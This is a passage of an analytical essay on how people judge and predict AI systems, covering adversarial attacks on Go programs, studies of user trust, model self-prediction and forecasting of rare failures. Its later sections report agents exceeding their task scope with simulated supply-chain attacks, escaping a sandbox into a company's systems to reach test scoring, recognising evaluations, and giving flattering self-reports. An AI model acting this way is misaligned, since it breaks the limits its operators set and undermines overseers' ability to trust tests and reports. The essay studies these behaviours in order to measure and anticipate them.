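The commentators' first reaction was reasonable given what they knew. Before the match, Lee expected to win easily, while the secretary-general of the International Go Federation gave the two players equal chances. Suppose an observer began with a 50% belief that AlphaGo was the stronger player, and expected the stronger player to win 80% of the games. AlphaGo's win in the first game raises that belief to 80%. With the rejection rates used earlier, move 37 lowers it to 50%, and AlphaGo's win in the second game raises it back to 80%. The observer could therefore reasonably have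 doubted the move when it was played and respected it after the game.

Some of AlphaGo's other moves looked bad because observers had misunderstood its goal. The program maximised its chance of winning, regardless of the margin, so it would choose a 99% chance of winning by 1.5 points over an 80% chance of winning by 20. Commentators took move 167 in the same game for a blatant mistake because it seemed to give Lee a chance. An Younggil suggested that a slack-looking move by AlphaGo might be better understood as a declaration of victory. Two people who read the board equally well can disagree about such a move if one judges it by points and the other by the chance of winning.

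Three days later, AlphaGo lost the fourth game. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, reported that the program made a mistake at move 79, when it estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and that this estimate did not drop sharply until around move 87. People who had called the program brilliant could fairly call move 79 a blunder.

### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Researchers have since found much worse blunders in stronger programs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary program by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run the copy's neural network on any position. It learnt only from its own moves, so it learnt to beat KataGo instead of imitating it.

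The most successful adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures it. It won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched about 2,400 times as much before each move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, often until one move before the capture.

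In this game, an observer who was 90% sure that KataGo's evaluation of the position was better than their own would have mistaken a blunder for a deep move, though they would have been right in almost any other game. A competent amateur who trusted their own judgment would have assessed the move more accurately.

The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but amateurs beat the adversary, so no single ranking by strength predicts all of these results. "Stronger" in the Bayesian calculation therefore has to mean stronger in this kind of position and against this opponent. The adversary's moves are also hard to label, because an amateur would be right to avoid many of them against another amateur, but they are excellent against KataGo.

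One of the researchers, a Go expert, learnt the method by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional given that handicap would almost never lose to anyone.

These failures might mean that KataGo lacks some knowledge or that it fails to use knowledge it has. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines should separate competence (what a system knows or can do) from performance (what it does on a particular test). For example, a person may miss a question they know the answer to because the print is too small, or guess correctly without knowing the answer.

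When KataGo had more time to search, the adversary won less often, so some of the losses came from limited search. But the adversary still won most games, which suggests that KataGo was also missing something about these positions.

Attempts to repair the weakness support the same conclusion. KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. A later version beat the original adversary in all 50 test games, but after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, the adversary won 47% of its games at a higher search setting. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The table gives results for tests in which the defending program used the same large amount of search.

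| Defence | Games won by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-written positions with rings | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive adversaries | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

The first two defences largely stopped the attacks the programs had trained against, but not new variants. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, because they can see that each involves surrounding a ring. Tseng and colleagues found that what the programs learnt from one variant didn't carry over smoothly to the next. This looks like missing competence, since a program that understood the general idea should have recognised slightly different versions of it.

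Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the win rates provide little evidence of how common such weaknesses are in other systems. But they show that a program can play at a superhuman level on average and still make blunders that an amateur would avoid.

### Judging the strategy or the outcome

Some people judge an agent's intelligence by how it chooses, and others by the outcome. In *Outcome or Strategy?*, Kryven, Ullman and colleagues (2016) showed people animations of a mouse searching a maze for food and asked them to rate its intelligence from 1 to 5. Some mice searched efficiently, while others forgot where they had been or moved partly at random. The researchers also varied where the food was, so an efficient mouse could be unlucky and an inefficient one lucky.

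In the first experiment, 12 people gave efficient mice almost the same rating whether the mice were lucky (4.7) or unlucky (4.6). In the second, 30 people rating online fell into two groups, and the larger group, of 19, judged the strategy.

| What the mouse did | Raters who judged strategy | Raters who judged outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Searched efficiently and was lucky | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Searched efficiently and was unlucky | 4.5 | 3.3 |
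| Searched less efficiently and was lucky | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Wandered and forgot where it had been | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Kryven and colleagues suggest that the people who judged by outcome may have credited the lucky mice with an invisible skill, such as a good sense of smell. Without such a skill, judging by outcome seems to be a mistake, because an efficient search is just as intelligent when the food is in the last room. But such an inference would have some basis, because the researchers simulated luck by giving the mouse correct information about where the food was. Watching each mouse in several mazes would have helped both groups of raters, because a mouse that goes straight to the food once may be lucky, but one that does so repeatedly probably knows something.

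The samples are small, so the study is better evidence that both ways of judging exist than of how common each is.

### From one answer to the next

Observers also use labels to predict what an agent will do on other tasks. Someone who sees a language model fail at simple arithmetic may call it stupid and expect it to fail at chemistry too. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the way people make such inferences the human generalization function.

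The researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and then asked again. They collected 18,972 responses covering 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs more likely to have an effect. They then trained a model to predict when people would change their estimates. On random pairs, it predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. So a failure seems to affect people's expectations of other tasks more often than a success does.

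Vafa and colleagues point out that a more capable model can be worse in use if people generalise wrongly about it. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user has one problem of each kind. The user correctly trusts the first model only with arithmetic and gets one right answer. The user assumes that the second can do all mathematics, gives it all three problems, and gets two right answers and one wrong one. If each right answer gives the user 1 unit of benefit, the second model is worse only if a wrong answer does more than 1 unit of harm.

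How well eight language models fitted the beliefs people would be likely to form about them depended on the stakes in the same way. GPT-4, the most capable, fitted best if users needed to be only 50% confident before relying on an answer, and worst if they needed to be 99% confident. But at 99% the scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they were based on predicted beliefs, not on users' actual decisions. I would therefore treat the reversal as a warning, not as a measurement of how much harm misplaced confidence does.

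People also assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them and people solved 67%, but the problems that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT. Yet for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chance of solving it by about 3.2 points, and of a person's chance by about 6.5. They also lowered their opinion of ChatGPT more after seeing it fail an easy problem than after seeing it fail a hard one.

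That inference makes sense for people, because someone who can't add probably can't do algebra. It misleads when the agent finds different things difficult than people do. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents wrong answers from a parenting chatbot. Other parents had rated the answers as equally useless, but some were more reasonable mistakes than others. If a parent asked which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install one would be a more reasonable mistake than advice on baby food. After seeing the more reasonable mistakes, 49% of parents chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% after the less reasonable ones. Most of the chatbot's answers were actually very useful.

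A more recent experiment found less of this effect. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. It made one, three or five errors, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. They were 23 cents when the errors were on the simplest diagrams and 25 when they were on the most complex, a difference that was not statistically significant.

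The data can't rule out an effect of two or three cents, which is as large as the effect of two extra errors. Easy errors also did more to lower what participants said they expected from AI in general. Anthis and colleagues suggest that the bids hardly differed because both patterns of error were equally easy to notice. People may not mind a tool that fails at easy tasks if they can tell which tasks it will fail at.

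### Stupid answers that people share

Many people know AI systems partly through their most absurd answers, such as advice to glue cheese to pizza or eat a small rock every day, or the claim that "strawberry" contains two Rs. In *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, Sarkar (2025) argues that people who ask these questions rarely want the information. They already know not to eat rocks, and want an answer they can laugh at and share. In that sense, he says, the stupid answer is correct, and a sensible one would disappoint them.

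Calling the answer correct uses the word loosely, since it would still be wrong for anyone who asked in earnest, and Sarkar accepts that less obvious errors can mislead people. But his account of why people share these answers matters for anyone using them as evidence. Suppose one system gives an absurd answer to one question in 1,000 and another to one in 100. An absurd answer to a randomly chosen question is ten times as likely from the second system. But if people try 10,000 questions on each system and share only the worst answer from each, both shared answers will almost certainly be absurd, so they are almost no help in judging which system is better.

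Sarkar also describes three common excuses for such answers. The first is the mechanism, for example that a language model processes text in chunks and doesn't see individual letters. The second is that the answer would be right in another context, as 9.11 is higher than 9.9 when they are software versions. The third is a bad source, such as the satirical article that the advice about rocks came from. Sarkar objects that all three shift the blame to the user. He may be right about blame, but the explanations can still help someone predict a model's answers. If a model miscounts letters because it processes text in chunks, it will probably miscount them in other words too, but the error is little evidence of how well it will answer chemistry questions.

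### Profiles instead of labels

Psychologists have had a similar problem with words such as "aggressive". Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed describing people by if–then profiles, which list how a person tends to behave in each kind of situation. Two children at a summer camp may be equally aggressive on average, but one lashes out when peers tease them and the other when adults tell them off. Someone who knows only the average will make the same prediction for both, and often be wrong about when each will lash out.

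KataGo plays better than any person in ordinary positions but badly misjudges positions where an opponent is surrounding a ring of its stones. A profile that includes both facts is more accurate than calling the program "brilliant", "stupid" or an average of the two.

The approach suits current AI systems because their abilities are uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls them "jagged", meaning that systems do well on difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that people badly misjudge how AI behaviour carries over from task to task because the systems lack some of the abilities behind human performance. People may also be slow to form profiles on their own. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

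But a profile helps only if the observer can recognise the situations in it beforehand. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) notes that small changes in phrasing or formatting can turn a good answer into a bad one in ways that are difficult to predict. If nobody can tell which phrasings will produce bad answers, the observer has to rely on the agent's average performance.

### When a label is good enough

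A label summarises a long record in one word, and it predicts well if the agent's ability is similar across tasks. Suppose a system answers two equally common kinds of question. An observer can either give every answer a 75% chance of being right or use a separate probability for each kind. The table compares the average logarithmic penalties of the two approaches when the probabilities are accurate.

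| Success on the two kinds of question | One figure for both | Separate figures |
|---|---|---|
| 77% and 73% | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 95% and 55% | 0.81 bits | 0.64 bits |

A profile that gives a separate success rate for each kind of question is almost no more useful than a single figure when the rates are close. But if they are far apart, someone who uses the single figure trusts the system too little on the kind of question it answers well and too much on the kind it answers badly.

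Even a crude label can be useful where abilities differ. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, participants repeatedly assigned mathematics problems to a person or to an AI system. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI system solved 66% of each. If there are equal numbers of easy and hard problems, always using people gets about 50% right, and someone who decides that the AI is better and always uses it gets 66%. The best policy, which uses people only for the easy problems, gets 72%, so relying on the label achieves most of the available gain.

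More participants went beyond the label when the researchers gave the system a name and a human-like manner. With that presentation, 34% chose the system for everything at the end of the experiment, compared with 15% when it appeared as a plain "black box".

Profiles also need more evidence than a single label. With 20 observations of a system that is right about 75% of the time, an observer can estimate its overall success rate with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If the observer divides those observations evenly among ten kinds of task, each estimate uses only two observations and has a standard error of about 31 points. Unless the true rates differ by about that much, the overall rate will usually predict better than the separate estimates. An observer who is new to a system may therefore do best with a rough label, and can replace it with a profile as the record grows.

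## Predicting and judging the choices of present AI systems

The developer of a language model has its complete program as well as its record, whereas someone judging a person has only the record. The model receives a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is finished.

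### Known weights without a short description

The developer can read all the model's weights, the learnt numbers that determine these probabilities. A developer who also recorded the random numbers used to pick the tokens can, in principle, rerun every step and get the same answer.

But the developer has no short description of the model that would give the same answer with less work. Llama 70B, a model from Meta, has about 70 billion weights, and producing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of them. A person doing one operation a second would need about 4,400 years to produce a single token. Training adjusted the weights automatically, so the program has no line written to make it refuse a certain request or prefer a cheaper option. This makes it hard to apply Dennett's design stance, which predicts a system's behavior from what its parts are for.

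Running a copy of the model still predicts its answer to a given text. But a developer usually wants to know something broader, such as how many of next month's conversations will contain a harmful answer. They can't run the copy on those conversations because they haven't happened yet.

### Sampling, wording and long tasks

Most chatbots pick tokens at random using the softmax rule, with a setting called temperature that is the inverse of $\beta$. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model whose output is "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If these are its probabilities at a temperature of 1, someone who knows every weight but not the random numbers can predict the output correctly at most 60% of the time. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales the results, giving 78%, 20% and 2%. At a temperature of 0, the output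 is always "cat".

Rewording a prompt can change a model's answer even at a temperature of 0, because the model is computing from different text. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein observed in a 2023 essay that when language models do something unexpected, their behaviour tends to depend on seemingly minor details of phrasing, sampling method and random seed. An observer who treats two phrasings as the same request will see the difference between the answers as noise, even if the model responds to each phrasing the same way every time.

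In long tasks, small variations add up because each action changes the model's next input. Suppose a model takes its most likely action 99% of the time at each of 100 steps. It will take the most likely action at every step in only about 37% of runs. The result may still be predictable if the model can correct its mistakes, just as a driver can reach the same destination by another road when one is closed. It is less predictable if some actions can't be undone.

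### Systematic and scattered errors

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time is easier to predict than one that gives a different wrong answer each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is of each type. They ran each model at least 30 times on most questions and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

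Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from run to run. "Error-incoherence" is variance's share of the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and close to 1 if its mistakes have nothing in common.

Hägele and colleagues tested Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In all of these areas, errors were more incoherent on questions that led the models to reason longer or take more actions. The difficulty of the questions may not fully explain this, because longer runs were also more incoherent than shorter runs on the same question, although about equally accurate.

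In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were less incoherent than those of smaller models on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy.

Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. If a model's error is 0.5, of which 0.4 is variance, averaging eight independent answers cuts the variance to 0.05 and the error to 0.15. Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, then falls from 80% to 33%. Hägele and colleagues found the expected drop in variance when they averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini. Averaging is rarely possible for real-world actions, because nobody can reset the world and try again.

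A high error-incoherence doesn't mean that a model is unpredictable. For programming tasks, the researchers scored each run by which tests the model's code passed. If a model passes a particular test with probability $p$, the squared error splits as follows:

$$1-p=(1-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

If a model passes a test with probability $p$, its variance, $p(1-p)$, is a fraction $p$ of its total error. This fraction is the model's error-incoherence, which describes the errors it makes, not how often it makes them. A model that passes in 99% of runs therefore has an error-incoherence of 99%, but anyone who predicts that it will pass will be right 99% of the time. A model that never passes has an error-incoherence of 0.

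### Do more capable systems act more coherently?

Sohl-Dickstein proposes that smarter agents tend to behave less coherently, an idea he calls the hot mess theory of intelligence. Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI assume the opposite, that a more intelligent system will pursue its goals more consistently. If Sohl-Dickstein is right, advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal relentlessly.

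His evidence was a small survey. Four people together listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and organisations. Five people ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent set of goals explains an entity's behaviour. Within each of three broad categories (living creatures, organisations and AI models), entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

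Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot study and notes that the participants were acquaintances of his with similar backgrounds, and that they disagreed widely about coherence. He adds that they may have rated clever entities as incoherent because they couldn't follow the entities' plans. For example, a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone even though we understand fewer of its actions. As with the chess novice, this makes impressions of coherence poor evidence about agents more capable than the observer.

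He also acknowledges that a less coherent agent could be more effective. For example, if an agent's capability rises from 10 to 100 while the share of it that serves a consistent goal falls from 60% to 30%, its effective capability still rises from 6 to 30. Sufficiently intelligent agents might also notice their own inconsistency and correct it.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) found that more capable models were more coherent in one respect. They tested whether a single number, interpreted as a model's degree of belief, could predict its answers to differently worded questions about the same case. In one setting, the models decided whether patients should be tested for kidney disease. The researchers asked for the probability that a patient had the disease, and also gave the models various decision rules. For example, a model might be told to recommend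 the test if the probability was above one third, or to treat missing a case as twice as bad as a needless test. These two rules are equivalent for an agent that maximises expected utility.

If $z$ is the model's belief and $\tau$ is the probability above which it should act, the odds that it acts are

$$\frac{P}{1-P}=e^{\alpha}\left(\frac{z/(1-z)}{\tau/(1-\tau)}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ is a general tendency to act and $\beta$ measures how closely the model follows its belief. For example, a model with a belief of 1/2 and a threshold of 1/3 has a ratio of 2 in the brackets. If $\alpha$ is 0 and $\beta$ is 3, the odds are 8 to 1, so it recommends the test 89% of the time.

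Smolin and Wilder collected 16 answers on each of 500 cases in each of three settings, including a game of hidden roles and forecasts of social science experiments. They inferred a model's belief from some of its answers and used it to predict others. For the most capable models, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs in the right order, where guessing would give 50%. Predictions for less capable models were much worse. For the best models, the formula used to make the predictions also worked well on a type of decision rule, or a whole setting, that the researchers hadn't used to fit it.

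These results are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues. Smolin and Wilder tested all of a model's answers to short questions, while Hägele and colleagues looked at errors, including those in long tasks. A capable model could have stable beliefs about most cases and still make scattered mistakes over hundreds of actions. Neither group measured whether a model keeps the same goal for weeks, which matters more for the arguments about danger.

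Hägele and colleagues also think there was little difference between what developers wanted and what they rewarded in these tasks, because the correct answer was clear. If developers reward the wrong thing, this difference adds to the bias, and may become the main source of error as more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds. The finding that errors are often scattered therefore shouldn't reassure a developer whose training target is wrong.

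### Asking a model to predict itself

A developer could also ask a model what it would do. Binder and colleagues tested whether models have special knowledge of their own behaviour. They asked each model about a property of the answer it would give to a question, such as the answer's second letter or whether it would favour short-term gains, without letting the model write the answer first. Before training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common response would. After training on examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy on new types of task rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

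The researchers then trained one model to predict another. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same facts about Llama, was right only 31.8% of the time. When the task was to predict GPT-4o, GPT-4o was right 49.4% of the time and Llama 36.6%. After training on more examples of Llama's behaviour, GPT-4o still predicted Llama less accurately than Llama predicted itself.

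In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed a trained GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on a different model's answers, without telling it anything about its new behaviour. Its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. They suggest that the model may work out its answer internally and then identify the property it was asked to predict.

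This would explain why the ability has narrow limits. Models couldn't predict the length of a long reply or the name of the main character in a story they would write, perhaps because they couldn't work out so much text before answering. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when a user questioned it. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes a related task, in which a model predicts what it will conclude about an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step.

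Someone who wants to know a single short answer can run the model. Self-prediction would be more useful for tendencies across many situations. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this kind of self-prediction in 12 models, using nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and giving in to a user who disagrees. Each evaluation covered a range of conditions. One measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each of many school and university subjects, then checked whether the model could predict in which subjects this happened most.

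The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the predictions are no help.

| What the model saw | Question about itself | Question about capable AI systems in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

A model's answers about itself predicted its behavior no better than its answers about AI systems in general. The average of other models' predictions about themselves did better, at 0.35, and the average of those models' actual behavior did best, at 0.53.

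Models also gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. When they had seen only a description and a high rate would be harmful, they gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI systems in general. A model's assurance that it wouldn't do something is therefore weak evidence that it won't.

The most advanced models did no better at predicting themselves, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a small improvement. Some of these models also behaved almost identically in every condition of some evaluations, which left little to predict.

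Blandfort and Pawar suggest a way to reconcile their results with the earlier ones. Training can teach a model to report a property of a single answer because that property is present in the calculation that produces the answer, whereas no single calculation contains a rate across many situations. They also found that training models on records of their own behaviour changed the behaviour. The trained models then partly described how they had behaved before the training, much as announcing a traffic forecast can make it wrong.

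Another model may predict a target model's behavior better than the target does. Blandfort and Pawar gave a separate model the target's record in some conditions and asked it to predict the target's behavior in the others. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with the target's behavior, compared with 0.19 when the target predicted its own behavior from the same record.

Prediction from outside is central to a research programme called Predictable AI, which Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues set out in 2023. They argue that anticipating where an AI system will perform well and safely should take priority over raising its performance. One of the programme's tools is an assessor, a separate model trained on past results to predict how a system will do on a new task. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and an assessor can identify the half of the tasks on which the system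 is right 98% of the time. Someone who uses the system only for those tasks may prefer it to one that is right 90% of the time but gives no warning of its errors. However, the assessor is reliable only while new tasks resemble the old ones.

### Using a model's explanations

Models can also explain a choice they have just made. One test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict the model's choice in a similar case. Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability.

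Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases. The model might decide whether a patient has heart disease, for example, and the second patient would differ from the first in at most two recorded features, such as age. Five other models predicted its answer for the second patient, with and without its explanation of the first. The researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

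$$\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A$ is the predictors' accuracy. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. The models' explanations produced between 11% and 37% of the possible gain. These figures may understate the explanations' value, because the formula's maximum is perfect prediction, even when a model's answer depends partly on chance.

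A model's own explanations were more useful than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This seems to conflict with Blandfort and Pawar's results, but the tasks were different. A model's explanation of one decision can mention a factor that also matters in a nearly identical case, even if the model can't accurately estimate how often it lies or misuses tools.

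Some explanations misled the predictors. In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which doing nothing would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to do nothing, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. A reader who believed the explanation would have predicted the second choice wrongly. The change suggests that the stated principle wasn't the whole reason for the first choice, although repeated runs would be needed to rule out chance.

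Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people and two AI judges to predict a model's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations helped both the people and the judges. They raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger judge's by about 15, since the stronger judge already predicted well without them. The benefit also depended on how the researchers had altered the original question. A single figure for how informative a model's explanations are may therefore depend as much on the test as on the model.

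### Forecasting rare behaviour

A model might behave well in every test and still cause harm once many more people use it. If one conversation in 100,000 goes badly, a test of 1,000 conversations will probably find nothing, but a million conversations will contain about ten failures.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from a small test by estimating the probability of a bad response to each request. A request that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 looks safe after one attempt, but it has a 0.1% probability of a bad response. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of requests rises.

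Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one request in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large $n$

$$-\log Q(n)=c\,n^{-k}$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest requests in the test. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad response, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The logarithm has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4 in powers of ten. If it keeps falling by a third each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the chance will be about one in 460 for 10,000 requests and one in 60 for 100,000.

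The researchers tested this on requests for dangerous information. They used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which assumed that a transformed version of the probabilities followed a bell curve, was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a system look safer than it is.

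The researchers also forecast how often models would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions, using 100,000 different sets of background instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But a model's choice on such a question may not match what it would do in a real task.

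Small risks can also add up even when no single request is especially risky. If each of 100,000 requests independently has a one-in-100,000 chance of a bad response, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

These forecasts don't require anyone to understand why the model fails, but they assume that the test requests come from the same source as the later ones. If users find a new way to provoke bad responses, the forecast no longer applies. Jones and colleagues also checked their forecasts only up to 1,000 times the number of requests used to make them, whereas a popular system may receive billions.

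### Judging an out-of-scope act

An observer can't tell from a single alarming incident how often a model would do the same thing again or why it did it.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave it a security task in a simulated environment, with the safeguards that normally block such activity switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack on simulated software outside the scope of the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

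These rates are more informative than any one run. GPT-6 Astra completed no attack in 71% of runs, so someone who saw only one run would probably have thought it stayed within scope. Over ten runs, the chance of seeing no completed attack is about 52% for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 3% for GPT-6 Astra. An observed rate of zero doesn't show that a model never completes attacks, because a model with a true rate of 6% has about a 5% chance of completing none in 50 runs.

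To find out why a model acted out of scope, an observer needs to know what options and information it had. The model may have misunderstood the scope or knowingly exceeded it. AISI tested this by giving GPT-6 Astra clearer instructions that ruled out everything except certain listed local parts of the environment. The model still completed an attack in some runs. Unclear instructions may therefore explain some of its behaviour, but they can't explain all of it.

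GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two earlier models never asked. An observer might have thought GPT-6 Astra the most careful of the three if they knew only about its requests, or indifferent to permission if they knew only about its attacks.

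A useful next test would be to change the reply to a clear "no" and leave everything else the same. If the attacks stopped, the model was probably treating the vague reply as permission. If they continued at the same rate, permission had little effect on the model's behavior. Each version would need many runs, because a difference between them could otherwise be due to sampling.

### Inferring a motive

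In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, Schneier and Raghavan describe this as an agent taking its goal too literally, not acting out of malice. They say its goal was to get the highest score it could on a test, and it broke in to steal the answers.

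In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a report on the agents' behaviour and reasoning. It concluded that the agents seemed to have acted mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Either motive would lead to the same break-in, but a full description of the scoring should have made the attack less likely if the agents wanted to understand the scoring, and should have made less difference if they wanted the answers. Comparing many runs with and without the description would test this better than the incident alone. Agents' stated reasons are useful evidence, but they may not predict what a model does when a detail changes, as GPT-5.2's explanation of its choice in the dilemma showed.

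METR also reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents (58%) joined the attack. This isn't the same kind of rate as AISI's 29.2%, because the agents exchanged messages. If one agent persuades hundreds of others, their choices are closer to one observation than to hundreds. The 58% therefore doesn't show what share would have attacked if each agent had worked alone.

Unwanted behaviour can also be coherent. According to Schneier and Raghavan, the attack involved thousands of actions over a weekend, and these seem to have served a common purpose.

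Schneier and Raghavan propose measuring the "Genie coefficient", the gap between what people ask for and what they mean. For example, an agent asked to save money on someone's phone plan might cancel the plan. They point out that many benchmarks measure how well models write code or pass exams, but none measures whether a system does what the user meant.

They don't give a formula, but AISI's change of instructions suggests one way to start. Suppose an agent cancels the plan in 20% of runs when the user asks it to save money, and in 2% when the user adds that the phone must keep working. The missing instruction accounts for the difference of 18 percentage points. The remaining 2% needs another explanation, because the agent had the information and cancelled anyway.

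The testers have to know what the user meant, and people may disagree about that. An agent could also do well with phone plans and badly with flight bookings, so a single coefficient would have the same weakness as a label such as "stupid". A reader of the essay notes the irony that the proposal would lead AI companies to aggressively pursue a target someone else had set. The reader adds that it may still be worthwhile, since people can choose one measure far more carefully than the countless tasks they give to agents.

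### From tests to use

The main objection to relying on measured rates is that a model may behave differently in use than in tests. AISI says the chief limitation of its results is that the models may have noticed signs that the environment was a simulation. This problem may be growing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra.

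If a model recognises that it is being tested, the measured rate of attacks could be too high or too low. Suppose a model recognises 80% of test runs as simulations. If it attacks in 35% of those runs, because it thinks nobody will get hurt, and in 5% of the others, the measured rate is 29%. In real use, where it never thinks it is in a simulation, the rate would be 5%. If the model instead behaves well when it thinks someone is testing it, and attacks in 5% of the runs it recognises and 35% of the others, the measured rate is 11% and the rate in real use is 35%. An observer who knows only the overall rate can't tell whether it is too high or too low.

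Comparisons between models are more reliable only if the models recognise tests about equally often and react in the same way when they do. A newer model might attack less often than an older one only because it is better at recognising simulations.

AISI replies that, based on its review of the transcripts and on earlier incidents, the model might attempt such behaviour outside a simulation. The Hugging Face incident supports this, since the agents broke into a real company's systems. But it also began in a test, with some safeguards switched off, so it doesn't show how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

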